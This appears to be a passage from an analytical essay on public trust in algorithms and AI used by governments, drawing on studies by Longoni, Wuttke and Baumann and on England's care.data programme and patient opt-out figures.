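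Longoni and colleagues' participants had less choice about what to blame, because the news story named an algorithm as the cause. In another of their studies, some participants read that a company had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and most of them assumed that people had made the decisions. This group rated the chance that another company would make the same mistake at 4.21. Participants who read the same story about an algorithm rated the chance that another algorithm would make the mistake at 5.14.

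The way journalists describe a scandal could therefore affect how far the distrust spreads. Australia's Robodebt scandal could accurately be reported as an algorithm raising false debts or as officials ignoring legal advice. Readers might become wary of other algorithms after the first account and of officials after the second.

People also judge AI partly by who uses it. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,200 American adults about police AI. Participants were clearly more supportive when a local sheriff used it than when the FBI did, and more willing to pay taxes and share personal data for it. Someone with these views could lose faith in the FBI's software and still accept the sheriff's. But warnings that an agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool well made no detectable difference, so a popular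 agency may keep public support for a system it can't run competently.

### More trust, less control

People could also turn against AI in government without any scandal, just by learning more about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this "failure by success". They suggest that citizens at first notice faster services but, as AI spreads, also notice that officials can no longer do the work without it and that its decisions are hard to check or challenge.

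To test the idea, Wuttke and colleagues ran an experiment with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read descriptions of three kinds of government work: taxes, welfare benefits and the risk assessments that courts use in bail decisions. For each kind, participants saw one of five versions, chosen at random. One version described how officials do the work now. Another described AI doing it and listed the benefits. The other three listed the same benefits, and each added a paragraph about a different risk: dependence on AI, opaque decisions or a lack of ways to contest decisions.

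Hearing only about the efficiency benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also increased agreement that citizens were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reading about any of the three risks reduced trust to below its level in the version with human officials. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 among people who read about dependence or opacity, and to 5.36 among those who read about the lack of ways to contest decisions. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

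Participants rated whether they could trust the government to act in citizens' interests and make good decisions, not whether they trusted the tax software. Reading a few paragraphs about one system changed their answers about the government as a whole, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted.

The results also suggest that opacity is not uniquely alarming, since dependence on AI worried people just as much. An open government could lose as much support by laying off its experts as it would by becoming secretive. However, the version about human officials had no matching paragraph on risks, although their decisions can also be hard to understand or challenge. Some of the difference may come from people reading criticism of AI but not of officials.

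### care.data: lawful but not accepted

England's care.data programme, a plan to collect patients' medical records, lost public acceptance without causing a false debt or a wrongful refusal. It did not use AI to judge anybody, but it is a useful comparison because it involved poor disclosure without error or harsh treatment, and because the government's legal authority was never seriously the problem.

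Under the plan described in *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015), software would copy details of most routine consultations once a month from the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the National Health Service (NHS). A national data centre would store the details and make them available for six purposes, including improving care and attracting medical research to England to help the economy grow. A 2012 law gave the centre power to obtain the data, and GPs had to hand over each patient's records unless the patient opted out.

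NHS England, which ran the programme, informed the public with a leaflet called "Better Information Means Better Care". It addressed the leaflet to households instead of individuals, so people could easily have mistaken it for junk mail. The leaflet explained the benefits but not the risks, and mentioned the name care.data only when directing readers to a website. It did not include an opt-out form or make clear who could use the data.

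Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the programme for six months. When it announced the suspension in February 2014, it accepted that patients needed more time to learn about the plan and their right to object (NHS England, 2014).

Carter and colleagues explain the failure through the idea of a social licence, which sociologists had earlier applied to professions and to industries such as mining. They argue that care.data failed to secure one because it gave people too few signs that it was trustworthy, disturbed the expectation that what patients tell a GP stays with the GP, and left people unsure whether it served the public or commercial interests. People who volunteer for a medical study seldom master the details of the consent form, but the form reassures them that someone is taking care, which the care.data leaflet did not do.

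In their view, a better leaflet would not have been enough, because public acceptance also depends on people believing that their contribution will benefit others and that nobody will exploit it. They contrast care.data with a Scottish programme that consulted the public and matched its safeguards to the risks of each project.

This account is convincing, but Carter and colleagues did not survey patients to test it. It also does not show which of the three problems mattered most. GPs had reasons to object because they would have lost control of their patients' data and had no extra help to answer questions. Their opposition may have done more to stop the programme than public opinion of the leaflet.

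### What survived care.data

The government closed the care.data programme on 6 July 2016 (Digital Health, *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review*, 2016). Fiona Caldicott, the national adviser on health data, had just proposed a new system of consent and opt-outs that went further than the one planned for care.data. The government promised to keep sharing data by other means in the statement announcing the closure (NHS, *Review of health and care data security and consent*). According to the statement, Caldicott had found that the public broadly trusted the NHS with confidential information.

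The programme lost its social licence, but the public apparently still trusted the NHS. Tjeerd-Pieter van Staa and colleagues, however, wrote that failed data-sharing projects had eroded public trust. Both views could be right if people trusted the NHS to treat them and keep their records but became warier of plans to share those records.

Few patients opted out of letting the national data centre share their identifiable information for purposes beyond their own care. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, England* (2016) put the share at 2.2 per cent in October 2016, and NHS Digital reported 2.4 per cent in March 2018. These figures may understate opposition, because objecting took some effort. Vezyridis also found that the opt-out forms varied so much that patients may have been confused about what they were choosing. The plan collapsed even though few people formally objected, so the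 number of people who resist is a poor guide to whether resistance succeeds.

In 2021 the NHS tried again with a new scheme to collect GP data. Kelly reported in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that about 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million, roughly 2 per cent of England's population, in June. The NHS delayed the scheme. Memories of care.data may have contributed to the opt-outs, but campaigners were urging people to opt out, which could explain the rise on its own. The two schemes were also very similar, so the opt-outs are weak evidence that distrust of one system spreads to different kinds of system.

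Opting out may not express distrust. In a survey described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64 per cent of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS had strong protections for their data, compared with 52 per cent on average. They were also more supportive than average of using patient data to develop digital tools. However, 41 per cent of those comfortable with the use of their own data reportedly said they had opted out. That is many times the opt-out rate in official records, so some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

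How much these opt-outs harm research is disputed. In *GPDOO numbers* (2026), the privacy campaign group medConfidential notes that some users of the data blame the 3 or 5 per cent who have opted out for irreparable damage to research, but argues that the best evidence shows no material effect. The group campaigns for patients' control over their records, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the share of people who have opted out is small.

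### Habit, experience and lack of choice

The best repeated survey, though now rather old, suggests that people became less accepting of AI over time, so growing familiarity may not reduce resistance after a scandal. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss residents the same questions in early 2022 and in the summer of 2023, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

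| Share of answers | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "not acceptable at all" | 23% | 30% |
| Only humans should decide | 18% | 26% |

Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven kinds of decision covered, and differences by education, gender and language region widened. No single failure explains the change, which came during a surge of news and political debate about AI. Acceptance can evidently fall without a scandal, so a drop after a scandal would not prove that the scandal caused it.

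The survey cannot rule out that people get used to AI over a longer period, because its two rounds were only 17 months apart and the second came less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Many people have since had far more experience of AI. In Wuttke and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 45.4 per cent of Britons who read about human officials wanted the state to use more AI. The paper gives the same percentage for a different measure, so one of the two may be a misprint. Even if the figure is correct, a single British survey could not show a recovery from the Swiss decline.

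General questions about AI may also hide how much people distinguish between its uses. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depend heavily on the setting. People tend to be more supportive when AI adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it threatens their rights, as in surveillance. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which medicine is among the areas where people accept AI least. Both findings may hold if patients welcome a program that helps a doctor read a scan but not one that chooses their treatment.

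Because people distinguish between uses of AI, a welfare scandal is less likely to turn them against AI in hospitals. But they can prefer one use to another and still lose some confidence in both. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to ask the same people about several uses before and after a scandal.

Personal experience could outweigh news of a distant failure. Even jobseekers in the Philippines who expected AI to harm them at work mostly chose the AI interviewer. But experience can also lower acceptance, as it did for the participants who gave up on unrelated algorithms after one performed badly. Few people can judge a fraud model or a credit score from experience, because they rarely learn whether it was right.

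Resistance matters less when people have no alternative. Unlike a dissatisfied shopper, someone on disability benefits cannot switch to another provider. Longoni and colleagues point out that such people can still decide not to apply, but the agency may then interpret the drop in applications as a drop in need. When people do apply because they need the money, the agency may mistake their lack of choice for approval.

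Governments have mostly continued to use automated and data systems after scandals. Australia responded to Robodebt by planning to regulate automated decisions rather than abandon them, and the Dutch benefits office was testing a new risk model by 2024. In England, the NHS has since built a national data platform to help run its services. In a 2026 statement, since revised, the National Data Guardian explained that patients could not use the national opt-out to keep their data off the platform, because the NHS was using the platform only to support care.
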